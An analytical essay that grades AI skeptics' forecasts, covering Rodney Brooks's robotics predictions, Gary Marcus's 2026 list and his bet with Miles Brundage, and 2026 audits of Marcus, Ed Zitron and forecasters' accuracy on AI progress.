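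Marcus was right about household robots in 2025. For 2026, he predicted that domestic humanoids such as Tesla's Optimus and Figure's robots would be "all demo and very little product". Tesla said in its third-quarter report that it had begun making its first production-quality Optimus units. With less than a month of the year left, Marcus is almost certainly right again, though he never specified how many robots would count as "very little".

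### Does a four-legged robot count?

Brooks predicted that nobody would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home before 2026, even in a laboratory. In January 2026 he wrote that nobody had. He praised the navigation of Amazon's Astro and of a vacuum cleaner from Matic, but neither can handle a step. He excluded small four-legged robots, which do climb steps, because they "flail their legs quickly to beat gravity". He argued that this makes them unsafe around children and that they can't do anything useful in a home.

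In the Hacker News thread that calvinfo started, bhelkey objected that the 2018 prediction mentioned neither children nor useful work, and that Brooks had added those conditions and then marked himself correct because no robot met them. Requiring safety around children seemed to bhelkey especially out of place for a laboratory demonstration.

Two others defended Brooks. LeifCarrotson argued that such robots charge through clutter rather than navigate around it, and asked whether a 1990s radio-controlled car with its trigger taped down would count too. Ntrails had always taken the prediction to be about useful robots in ordinary family homes, and thought that "navigate" implied noticing the clutter and responding to it.

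bhelkey is right about the text. The prediction names steps, clutter and narrow pathways, and a robot that gets past all three satisfies it, however little else it can do. LeifCarrotson's argument is better than the one Brooks used because it relies on the original words, as bhelkey partly conceded. Ntrails's reading makes sense for the two product dates, since nobody would buy a home robot that endangers children, but not for the demonstration.

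Companies already sell four-legged robots that can climb steps, some for a few thousand dollars. Without the exclusion, if one of these robots could get around almost any home, Brooks would have been wrong about the dates for the demonstration, the expensive product and the affordable one.

Elsewhere in the same post, he gave better reasons for excluding them. Four-legged robots still slip on things like towels and cardboard, and they are wider than people. Both faults matter in a home full of clutter and narrow gaps. He also mentioned that they can't open unfamiliar doors, but the 2018 text doesn't require that.

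Nobody in the dispute cited a test that would settle it, though one would be fairly easy to design. Testers could put a robot in homes it had never seen and have it try to reach a particular room without human help. If "almost any" means 90% of homes, success in all of 29 homes would be convincing, because a robot that succeeds in only 90% of homes would do that less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

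The closest laboratory result came in April 2025, when the start-up Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. The robots had wheels and could not have climbed steps. Brooks's prediction therefore probably held because nobody had shown a robot passing the test, rather than because four-legged robots don't count.

The word "navigate" may make this prediction hard to grade later. Brooks didn't say that the robot must find its own way, and an operator in a headset could steer a humanoid around many homes. He would surely refuse to count that, as he did with driverless taxis, and he would have a stronger case here because the operator would be doing the navigating.

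In July 2026 Brooks wrote that his product dates of 2030 and 2035 were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated the robot yet. But a delay makes a "no earlier than" date more likely to be correct, so he was again treating these dates as estimates of when the product would arrive.

He also never defined "affordable". Wladawsky-Berger quoted his argument that robots can't get cheaper the way computer chips did, because they have to move real weights. Robots might be four times as large as they need to be, so their prices might fall to a quarter of what they are now. That would bring NEO down to $5,000, and households would disagree about whether that is affordable.

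### Parcels, elder care and hands

Brooks predicted that nobody would demonstrate a robot leaving a package inside the door of a house before 2025. In 2019 a carmaker and a humanoid company released a video of a robot getting out of a van, climbing three steps and leaving a package at a house. Brooks dismisses the video as theatre, but even if taken at face value it doesn't contradict his prediction, because the robot left the package on the front stoop.

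The same detail will probably decide the second prediction, that no systems will be deployed before 2028. The Swiss company Rivr began trials in Austin in 2025 with a four-legged robot on wheels that can climb steps and leave a parcel at the door, so Brooks went too far when he said in January 2026 that nobody had demonstrated anything at all like this. But a company would have to get its robots into people's houses by the end of 2027 to prove the prediction wrong. Brooks considers it settled and graded it early in July, along with the one about elder care.

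The elder care prediction looks safer. A robot would have to help with several tasks that involve lifting or supporting a person. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reported that 1X was still working on help for elderly and disabled people, and Brooks says nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks. He calls his date far too optimistic, since he had expected governments to see the shortage of carers coming and pay for the basic research.

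The prediction about dexterous hands is the hardest to grade because "dexterous" and "generally available" are both vague. Anyone with $20,000 can order a NEO. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reported in July that NEO's new hands have touch sensors and can control their grip force, but that the robot still lacked the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores. A lenient judge could mark Brooks wrong as soon as 1X delivers these hands in quantity, several years before 2030, though a strict judge would want to see them do many different things. OpenAI's five-fingered robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019, but it managed the hardest scrambles only about one time in five, and the skill didn't transfer to other objects.

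The new hands support the diagnosis in Brooks's essay, since a leading company has added the sensors he said were missing, but they weaken the case for his forecast. When a commenter suggested training robots on other kinds of sensor data, Brooks replied that he was "not arguing against any of those solutions", only against relying on ordinary cameras as Tesla and Figure do. If companies start collecting data on touch and force, that argument no longer applies to them, and his prediction for 2036 depends mainly on his rule that robots take more than ten years to get from the laboratory to profitable use, and on how bad a hand has to be to count as "pathetic".

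## 2026: the critic's list for the year and the bet that runs to 2027

Marcus's 2026 list, which includes the prediction about home robots, is far shorter than his 2025 list of 25. He promised "six or seven predictions" and made five about the world, plus one about his own accuracy that he numbered as the seventh. The new list is harder to get right because he dropped the three "continue to haunt" predictions, which were among his safest for 2025.

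His own grade is still to come. With less than four weeks of the year left, the predictions stand like this:

| Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Almost certainly correct for 2026, open for 2027 |
| Humanoid home robots are all demo and very little product | Almost certainly correct |
| Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI escalates | Probably correct, but nothing to measure it by |
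| 2025 becomes known as the year of the peak bubble | Wrong so far |
| The backlash against generative AI grows, and AI is an issue in the midterm elections | Correct |
| The list does worse than the one for 2025 | Correct if the bubble counts as a miss |

Outsiders have tried to write the missing resolution criteria. A commenter on Manifold's market about Marcus's predictions for 2029 recommended the criteria from a market on the 2026 list. The creator of the 2029 market agreed they were better defined but doubted they would lead to the right verdict more often. The creator was also reluctant to let a language model settle the bets, since some were about whether language models still make stupid errors.

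### AGI and the new approaches

Marcus thought few people would still publicly disagree with him about AGI, and was astonished at how much the mood had changed in a few months. The mood soon changed back. Musk issued his new forecast of superhuman AI in August 2026. At about the same time, Sam Altman said in an interview, which Marcus quoted with scorn, that he now thought a short path to superintelligence was possible, though he had not thought so a year earlier. On 8 October the State of AI Report ended its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027".

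*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the prediction does not define AGI. It contrasts this with the LEAP panel, a spring 2026 survey of experts and superforecasters, which required AGI to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050.

Marcus didn't define AGI in his 2026 list, but his bet with Miles Brundage gives a rough test, because both men accept that doing eight of its ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Nobody has shown that a system can do eight, so Marcus should be right that AGI won't arrive in 2026.

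Marcus's prediction that work on new approaches such as world models would "escalate" is much harder to get wrong. A world model is a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, for instance when a robot pushes a cup. Marcus didn't say whether he meant money, papers or results, so an increase in any of them would make the prediction correct.

Marcus's best example of neurosymbolic AI may come from mathematics. Language models now write proofs in Lean, a programming language with a checker that accepts a step only if it follows by strict rules. This pairs a neural network with rule-based software, which fits his description of neurosymbolic AI. But the language model finds the proof, so people who think language models are enough can use the example against him.

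### The year of the peak

In September 2025, investors got very excited about Oracle's deal to supply OpenAI with computing power, and Marcus declared "peak bubble". He repeated the claim in his list for 2026 and added that Wall Street had begun to lose confidence in generative AI in 2025.

AI shares crashed after peaking in October 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026), the S&P 500 index of large American companies set its record early that month and then briefly fell more than 11% below it. Nvidia set its own record on 6 October. On 1 December, Nvidia's shares were still about 34% below their record, and the index was 5.3% below its own.

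Oracle is the exception. Its shares fell about 61% between Marcus's "peak bubble" post and his *Game over, man* (2026). The investor Steve Eisman, known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, put the fall from Oracle's high at nearly 70%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Steve Eisman on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement and AI Market Risk* (2026).

The year's stock market listings are harder to square with a loss of confidence in 2025. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) listed the largest sums that companies have raised by going public:

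| Company | Date | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November 2026 | About $81 billion |
| SpaceX | June 2026 | About $75 billion |
| SK Hynix (memory chips) | July 2026 | $26.5 billion |
| Saudi Aramco (oil) | 2019 | $25.6 billion |

The top three all went public in 2026 and have large AI businesses. If investors had turned against AI in 2025, they would hardly have given these companies this much money.

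Marcus did better on Anthropic's price. Six days before the listing, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the company had hoped for a value of $2 trillion and would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion. The offer price therefore valued it at 1.75 × 83 / 97.17 ≈ $1.5 trillion. On the 16th Marcus had also warned that such shares would be hard to sell during a crash, but buyers pushed the price up 17% on a day when the main American indexes hit seven-month lows.

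Anthropic's accounts support Marcus's date less well than his older argument that language models are a poor business. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported revenue of $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion for all of 2025. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months, though much of that was a one-off charge. Marcus wrote that no language model company had ever been demonstrably profitable, except in one quarter when, by his account, Musk heavily subsidized Anthropic.

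The crash also had causes largely unrelated to that argument. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports about his personal conduct. Marcus had reason to think this mattered for the economics of AI, since Nvidia had been financing many of the companies that buy its chips. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that President Trump then intervened to bring Huang back, and that Wall Street had its best day since April 2025. Most of the losses still remained, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak*.

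Marcus admitted on 13 November that inflated valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". But he had already written that valuations "may go up before they fall", so no rise in share prices can prove him wrong. His remaining claim is about which year people will look back on as the peak, and based on prices so far, they will pick 2026.

### An election issue

Marcus also predicted that the backlash against generative AI and deregulation would grow, and that AI would be an election issue for the first time in the midterms. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that lawmakers who had campaigned against data centres were about to take control of Congress. The Democrats won both chambers. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned Anthropic's chief executive in a letter that the company's listing could bring risk into the financial system. On the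 day of the listing, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters.

That is enough to call AI an issue, which is a low standard, but it doesn't show that AI changed many votes. Voters had plenty of other reasons to turn against the party in power. Marcus could have made a bolder claim by predicting a poll figure, as Cotra did for 2025 with the share of Americans who name technology as the country's top problem.

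Marcus added that Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI because of the backlash. Nobody can grade that wording, but Trump has not distanced himself yet, since he stepped in to restore the head of Nvidia. The State of AI Report grades predictions with several parts on all their conditions, not just the easiest. Under that rule, Marcus gets the point only because he hedged the part about Trump.

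### A prediction about the other predictions

Marcus expected this list to be less accurate than the last one "for a happy reason". He thought the field had been stuck on language models but was now more open to new ideas, so it might surprise him.

This has an odd effect on his score. His 16 out of 17 for 2025 is 94%. One miss among five brings him down to 80%, which makes the prediction about his accuracy come true:

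| Correct among the other five | Prediction about his accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Wrong | 5 of 6 |
| 4 | Correct | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | Correct | 4 of 6 |

The first miss doesn't count against him. On the grades above, he would get 5 of 6, missing only the bubble prediction, but the reason he gave for a miss would be wrong. That prediction failed because investors kept paying more for the old approach to AI, not because new approaches upset it.

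### A bet at ten to one

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage made a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks.

These odds are very good for Marcus. Let p be the probability that AI manages eight tasks, and count a donation to his chosen charity as his gain:

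Marcus's expected gain = 20,000(1 − p) − 2,000p = 20,000 − 22,000p

Marcus's expected gain is positive whenever p, the chance that AI passes, is below 10/11, or about 91%. Someone who thought AI had an even chance of passing would expect to gain $9,000 on average by taking his side. By accepting the bet, Marcus showed only that he put the chance below 91%, which hardly anyone would have doubted. He and Brundage later added a note telling readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

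They also promised to donate their own stakes whatever happens, so the winner decides where all $22,000 goes. This doesn't change the break-even point. Marcus could direct his own $2,000 without betting, so the bet is worth more to him than not betting if 22,000(1 − p) > 2,000, which again means p below 10/11.

The terms are much stronger evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's, because Brundage needed to be over 91% sure of winning to expect a gain. If the ten tasks were independent and equally hard, AI would need about an 89% chance of completing each one to have a 91% chance of completing at least eight. In early January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, Marcus's side of the bet had an expected value of about $16,000.

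Some of Brundage's allies thought the tasks, as well as the odds, were too generous to Marcus. The blogger Scott Alexander complained, in a passage copied into the *Miles Brundage* page of the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, that Marcus's public statements make AI sound like mostly hype, while the bet is about Nobel-quality discoveries and Pulitzer-quality books. Alexander worried that AI might make such a discovery in 2026 but fall short on the book, and that Marcus could then claim victory over the optimists. A commenter on the announcement similarly argued that prize-winning work would be closer to superintelligence than to AGI. By that standard, Marcus could win the bet even after AGI had arrived.

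The two men didn't name the judges but will choose a panel by agreement. The panel will have broad discretion and months to deliberate, so the result may not come until well into 2028. The judges may credit AI with a task that nobody has tried if they think it could be done with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The bet allows some tailoring to each task but not ten completely separate systems.

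### The ten tasks

The first four tasks are things an ordinary adult might do, the next two need an expert, and the last four are at the limit of what the best people can do. An AI that does all of the first six still needs to do two of the last four.

| | Task | What the verdict may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and the characters' motives | How many films, and whether one invented detail is a failure |
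| 2 | Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | What "reliably" means |
| 3 | Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times | What makes a hallucination "obvious" |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | How many games "almost any" allows AI to fail |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Whether one invented case in many briefs is a failure |
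| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | How hard the judges look for bugs |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | The judges' taste |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The judges' taste |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Whether mathematics counts, and how much people helped |
| 10 | Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Success on 20 papers out of 20 |

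On 2 September 2026, Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks in the bet. His forecast for 2025 had been no more than four, and Taylor quoted him as adding that he wouldn't be shocked if AI solved none.

**Films, novels, obituaries and briefs (1, 2, 3 and 5).** Current models can do all of these well at least some of the time. The dispute will be over mistakes, because each task's wording rules out either made-up facts or unreliability. A system that passes when a judge tests it on three novels may fail when tested on three hundred. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave AI a 99% chance of handling novels before 2030.

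**Video games (4).** Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in July that has AI play a complex board game repeatedly to see whether it learns from its attempts. The results suggested that AI struggles to do so, which bears directly on this task. But the test covers one game, and AI companies have since released better models.

**Code (6).** By early 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, though "not perfectly", as Planned Obsolescence put it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some software jobs that take a person years or even decades, provided the results are easy to check. For a 90% success rate, it expected the limit to be closer to hours or days. Much of Marcus's disagreement with the optimists is about this gap, since they tend to cite tasks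 AI can do and he looks at whether it does them every time.

**Books and screenplays (7 and 8).** The closest evidence comes from Cotra's August review of her forecasts. She had asked whether AI could turn a single paragraph of instructions into an original text game or visual novel as good as some well-known ones. Both AI models she consulted rated this "pretty clearly not met yet", according to Planned Obsolescence. They rated an easier version as probably met, and their answers cited games on sale that their makers advertise as almost entirely AI-made. This suggests AI can produce works of this kind, but it doesn't show that AI can reach prize-winning quality.

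**Discoveries (9).** In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but few results in any science are of higher calibre. A strict judge could still object that the task requires "scientific discoveries", in the plural, with little or no human involvement. This is close to the case Alexander feared.

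**Proofs (10).** The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also in Lean. It first ran to 17.4 million lines, and Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Marcus and Brundage have eased this task by limiting it to proofs that rely on results already in formal mathematics libraries, or a limited number of pages away from them. An AI that can handle a machine-checked proof as long as the Riemann one can very probably do this for ordinary papers. The remaining difficulty is getting a perfect score. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would get 20 out of 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and one that succeeds on 99% would do so 82% of the time.

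The 76,000 lines might also help with the code task, since they far exceed 10,000 lines and the checker rejects any with a logical error. But a proof isn't a program that a customer ordered, so Marcus could fairly refuse to count it.

"Approximately zero" was already a strict count in September, and November's proofs make it look out of date. A lenient judge could now pass AI on seven tasks: films, novels, obituaries, briefs, code, discoveries and proofs. Brundage would then need only the video games to win, even if AI still couldn't write a good screenplay. A strict judge might allow only the proofs. With a year to go, the choice of judges may affect the result as much as anything the AI companies release.

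### Claims for 2029, and offers to Musk

Four of the ten tasks go back to 2022. In that year Marcus claimed that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do these five things:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
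- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

He would lose if AI managed three. The bet with Brundage leaves out the cook because it excludes physical work.

Marcus was answering Musk, who had told Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus writes in *Elon Musk Is Wrong About AI* that the wager began as a $100,000 offer. By June it had reached $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicly offered Musk the bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, but he didn't accept.

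When Musk made his guess about 2025, in April 2024, Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it was wrong. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising the bet to $10 million. Musk ignored both offers and a third in 2026.

If the stakes were equal, these offers are better evidence of what Marcus believes than the bet he made. At even odds, he would expect to lose money unless he thought Musk's chance of winning was below 50%, and a million dollars is far more than $2,000. Musk's silence is weaker evidence of his own views, because he is so rich that he has little to gain from winning.

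The Metaculus forecasters who expected Marcus to beat Brundage also expected him to lose on the 2022 claims, giving a 96% chance in early 2025 that AI would do more than two of the five tasks before 2030. The two forecasts are compatible because doing three of five tasks by the end of 2029 is far easier than doing eight of ten by the end of 2027. But judging Marcus by the Brundage bet alone overlooks his earlier, much riskier prediction on some of the same tasks.

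In July 2026 Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, judged that the 2022 claims had been virtuous to make but were not very good. He seems right on both counts. Marcus named tasks, a date and a threshold when most people arguing about AGI named none of them. But with three years left, AI has very probably completed the proof task, and a lenient judge would say it has also completed the film, novel and code tasks.

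## 2026: outside audits of skeptics' records

Marcus himself chose his five tasks for 2029 and everything on his yearly lists. Someone who reads all of a writer's work can also grade the claims he left off his lists. In 2026 Dave Goldblatt did this with Marcus's newsletter, and Dan Luu graded Ed Zitron, an AI skeptic who keeps no list of predictions. Benjamin Todd then compared predictions from several groups of forecasters, few of them skeptics, with what AI had done.

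### 2,218 claims from one newsletter

In March 2026 Goldblatt published *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, with verdicts on 2,218 claims from the 474 posts that Marcus had written since May 2022. He used Anthropic's Claude to judge each claim against the evidence as of 2 March. As a cross-check, he used ChatGPT to group the claims into 164 themes and compare them with the AI companies' own documentation, then reconciled the two sets of results.

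Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was more often right than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and did best when he pointed to a specific technical fault. According to figures Goldblatt gave in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces, the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble. The remaining claims in each group include some that the evidence couldn't yet settle.

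Marcus did worst on the claim that deep learning is "hitting a wall". According to Goldblatt, Marcus repeated it more often as the evidence against it grew. He doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the analysis.

Most of these claims are not predictions like those in Marcus's yearly lists. In one entry, from February 2023, he claimed that driver-assistance systems work under easy conditions but are nowhere close to handling the real world. This describes the cars of early 2023 and has no deadline. Claude marked it "supported", but a reader can't tell whether that means it was true when Marcus wrote it or still true three years later, which matters because the technology changes quickly.

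Other entries are hardly worth grading. A commenter called cortesi found many supported claims that were vague, obvious or just opinion, such as "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Marcus gets the same credit for that claim as for a correct forecast that most experts disputed.

Counting every repetition also lets a writer's favourite subjects dominate his score. Suppose the 68 or so supported claims about hallucinations all make one correct point, and the 26 or so contradicted claims about the bubble all make one mistaken point. The writer is then right on 72% of his claims (68 out of 94) but only half of his points. Repetition doesn't always help Marcus, because he repeated his weakest claims too, but his total depends partly on what he chose to write about.

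Another commenter suggested marking down a true claim when its author uses it to support a false one. If Marcus writes that chatbots make things up and concludes that the industry is about to collapse, Goldblatt's method gives him one hit and one miss. But the collapse is the post's main point, and even enthusiasts would accept that chatbots make things up.

### Claude as the judge

No person checked Claude's verdicts. A commenter called dvt asked what evidence supported the verdicts. He had put aside a game of his own because a language model was so erratic at judging the players' arguments. Goldblatt conceded that Claude had stored its verdicts without reasons or sources, so a reader had only "Claude said so". He called the data closer to a first draft than a final verdict.

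Using Claude to judge Marcus's record is circular, because Marcus argues that language models are unreliable. If he is right, a language model's verdict in his favour is weak evidence. Goldblatt admitted that he had no good answer to this problem. Claude might be biased towards AI companies because one made it, which would make a result favourable to Marcus more convincing. But a model might also accept confident claims too readily.

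Goldblatt asked readers to report any verdicts they thought were wrong. One reader, latexr, refused to do work that Goldblatt should have done himself. The work wouldn't have taken very long. If two people had graded 200 random claims, they could have estimated the share of correct ones to within about seven percentage points, since 2 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07. They could also have counted how often they disagreed with Claude and with each other.

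*How did Leo do?* (2026) audited an optimist in a similar way that month. It used Claude to check the main claims of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted very fast progress, and Google's Gemini to criticise the results twice. The verdicts still came from a language model, but Claude drew on web searches and the author published the sources. Readers could therefore look at the evidence for a verdict, which Goldblatt's readers couldn't do.

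### Ed Zitron, who keeps no list

Zitron runs a public relations firm and hosts a podcast, and his newsletter had more than 80,000 subscribers when Wired profiled him. He predicts that AI companies will fail and that their products will not get much better. Since he doesn't collect these predictions, anyone grading them has to decide what counts as a prediction.

In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu says he had seen a Reddit post mocking Zitron's record and suspected that its author, writing on a forum for people who want AI to advance quickly, might have picked the worst examples. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without telling it to favour right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts they came from. He dropped predictions that ChatGPT had misread, usually in a way that would have counted against Zitron, as well as those that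 could not be proved false or were almost certain to come true.

Luu worked through one example in detail. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, no longer knew how to grow. He thought they were pushing AI into everything out of desperation. These are the companies' results by calendar year, in billions of dollars:

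| Company | Revenue, 2023 | Revenue, 2025 | Operating profit, 2023 | Operating profit, 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 135 | 201 | 47 | 83 | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 307 | 403 | 84 | 129 | 23% |
| Microsoft | 228 | 305 | 101 | 143 | 18% |

All three grew faster in the first half of 2026 than in 2023. Zitron gave no date for Meta's death, so he could still say it hasn't happened yet, as Luu acknowledges. The figure that best supports him is Meta's profit growth, which slowed from 48% in 2024 to 10% in the first half of 2026. But Meta's revenue is growing by 30% a year, so it has not run out of ways to grow.

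Luu also examined the reasoning behind the predictions, which a hit rate doesn't measure. Zitron cited a fall in Facebook's users as evidence against Meta, apparently using data from Similarweb, which estimates websites' traffic from outside. Meta's own figures show no lasting fall. Zitron's evidence against Google was that one executive had damaged its search engine. Luu, who used to work at Google, replied that changes that annoy users can bring in more money. A colleague there had told him in 2013 that ads earned more each time Google made them look a little more like search results.

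Luu's overall verdict is that Zitron has been "wrong on roughly everything". These are some of the clearer cases:

- **Gemini.** Zitron called Google's target of 500 million users so unrealistic that its chief executive should have been fired. By autumn 2025 the company was already reporting more than 650 million, as Willison noted, and Luu gives 750 million for the end of the year.
- **Cursor.** Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, quotes Luu's entry on this maker of programming software. Zitron expected a fire sale and thought that even $10 billion was implausible. Fortune (2026) gave the company's value as $29.3 billion in March, and it sold for $60 billion later in the year.
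- **The bubble.** Zitron said it would pop no later than the second quarter of 2026.

A verdict can depend heavily on when someone grades the prediction. Luu published his audit before the autumn crash in AI shares. On 5 November Marcus wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped", and a grader who started that week might have been more lenient with everyone who had predicted that it would pop. Zitron would still have missed his deadline, but only by months. Goldblatt graded the 63 bubble claims in March, so any claims without a deadline may need grading again.

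### What Luu left out

According to the Reddit post, Zitron had wrongly predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction was correct. But Luu didn't give Zitron credit for it, because a company that loses money has to get more to stay in business.

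This choice lowers Zitron's hit rate, and Luu explains it with the Brier score. If a forecaster makes ten predictions with near certainty and gets them all wrong, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome is about 1, the worst possible score. Adding 990 truisms, also predicted with near certainty, lowers the average to about 0.01, which looks excellent even though the truisms add no information about whether to trust the first ten predictions.

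The same rule would remove Marcus's three claims that errors would "continue to haunt" AI in 2025. That would lower his score on that year's high-confidence predictions only slightly, from 91% to 89%, with half a point for each arguable prediction.

Luu's audit has weaknesses of its own. He says he has no strong position for or against AI progress and no particular financial stake in AI companies, but he plainly can't stand Zitron's writing. He wrote the audit after four hours' sleep and thinks it almost certainly contains several errors. He made one correction after a reader persuaded him that a prediction he had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. He thinks a team grading independently would do the job better, but doubts that anyone would want to put in the effort. These weaknesses don't change the facts the audit cites, such as Meta's revenue and the price of Cursor.

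Other people who selected from Zitron's work came away with very different impressions. The commenter simianwords collected statements from 2024 that AI was close to its limits, and nearly all of them look bad now, but someone defended the claim that AI video "won't get truly fixed just by waiting a year" by arguing that "fixed" meant having a business that justified the cost. Another reader, whom Tsai quotes, said Zitron is right that AI companies probably won't earn enough to meet their commitments, that managers push AI on their staff without understanding it, and that too many data centres could cause a financial crisis. None of these serious worries has a date, so they aren't yet evidence that he forecasts well.

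Zitron's predictions have since become harder to grade. Luu found wrong ones up to November 2025, but most later ones were impossible to falsify or had not yet come due. He quotes Zitron as deciding that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time". When Vanity Fair asked about his mistakes since 2024, Zitron said he had learned a lot in those two years, according to Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* Brooks and Marcus have both made vague predictions too, but they still publish new ones with dates and revisit old ones. Skeptics who do this may well be more careful, so Zitron's record is a poor guide to Brooks's and Marcus's.

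### Nearly everyone was too slow

Goldblatt didn't compare Marcus with anyone else. Luu rated Zitron's reasoning as about average among the well-known futurists he had graded in an earlier audit, but their predictions were much older than Zitron's. In October 2026 Todd compared people who had been forecasting the same 18 months of AI progress. Many of the forecasts came from the LEAP panel, which Todd had joined in August 2025 and which also surveys the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. These are some of the forecasts and results:

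| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
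| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Nobody had formally validated the September result in mathematics when Todd wrote, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November came 28 years earlier than the researchers had forecast. Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster did even worse. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers somewhat less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

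He has an interest in this conclusion, because in March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. But he graded himself by the same figures as everyone else. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his ranges and two were much too low. He had also put the chance that AI would solve a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, which gives him a squared error of (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86.

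He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%.

"Almost everyone" is too sweeping, however. In the survey that Epoch AI described, the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the actual results, including on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. Those forecasters were predicting only a year ahead, but Todd's conclusion is still more likely to be right about superforecasters and the public than about people like those surveyed.

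### What this means for skeptics

If most forecasters expected too little of AI on these tests, a skeptic who expected even less would have been further off. Marcus's hit rate doesn't reflect this, because he didn't forecast any test scores. But Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, in July 2025, and reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". That remark now looks like one of Marcus's worst misses. He never put it on a list, and unless he also made it in his newsletter, it isn't among Goldblatt's 2,218 claims either.

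Todd's figures are less of a challenge to Brooks, because most of his open predictions are about machines that move people or objects. A score on a mathematics test is no evidence that a robot can carry a parcel up a step.

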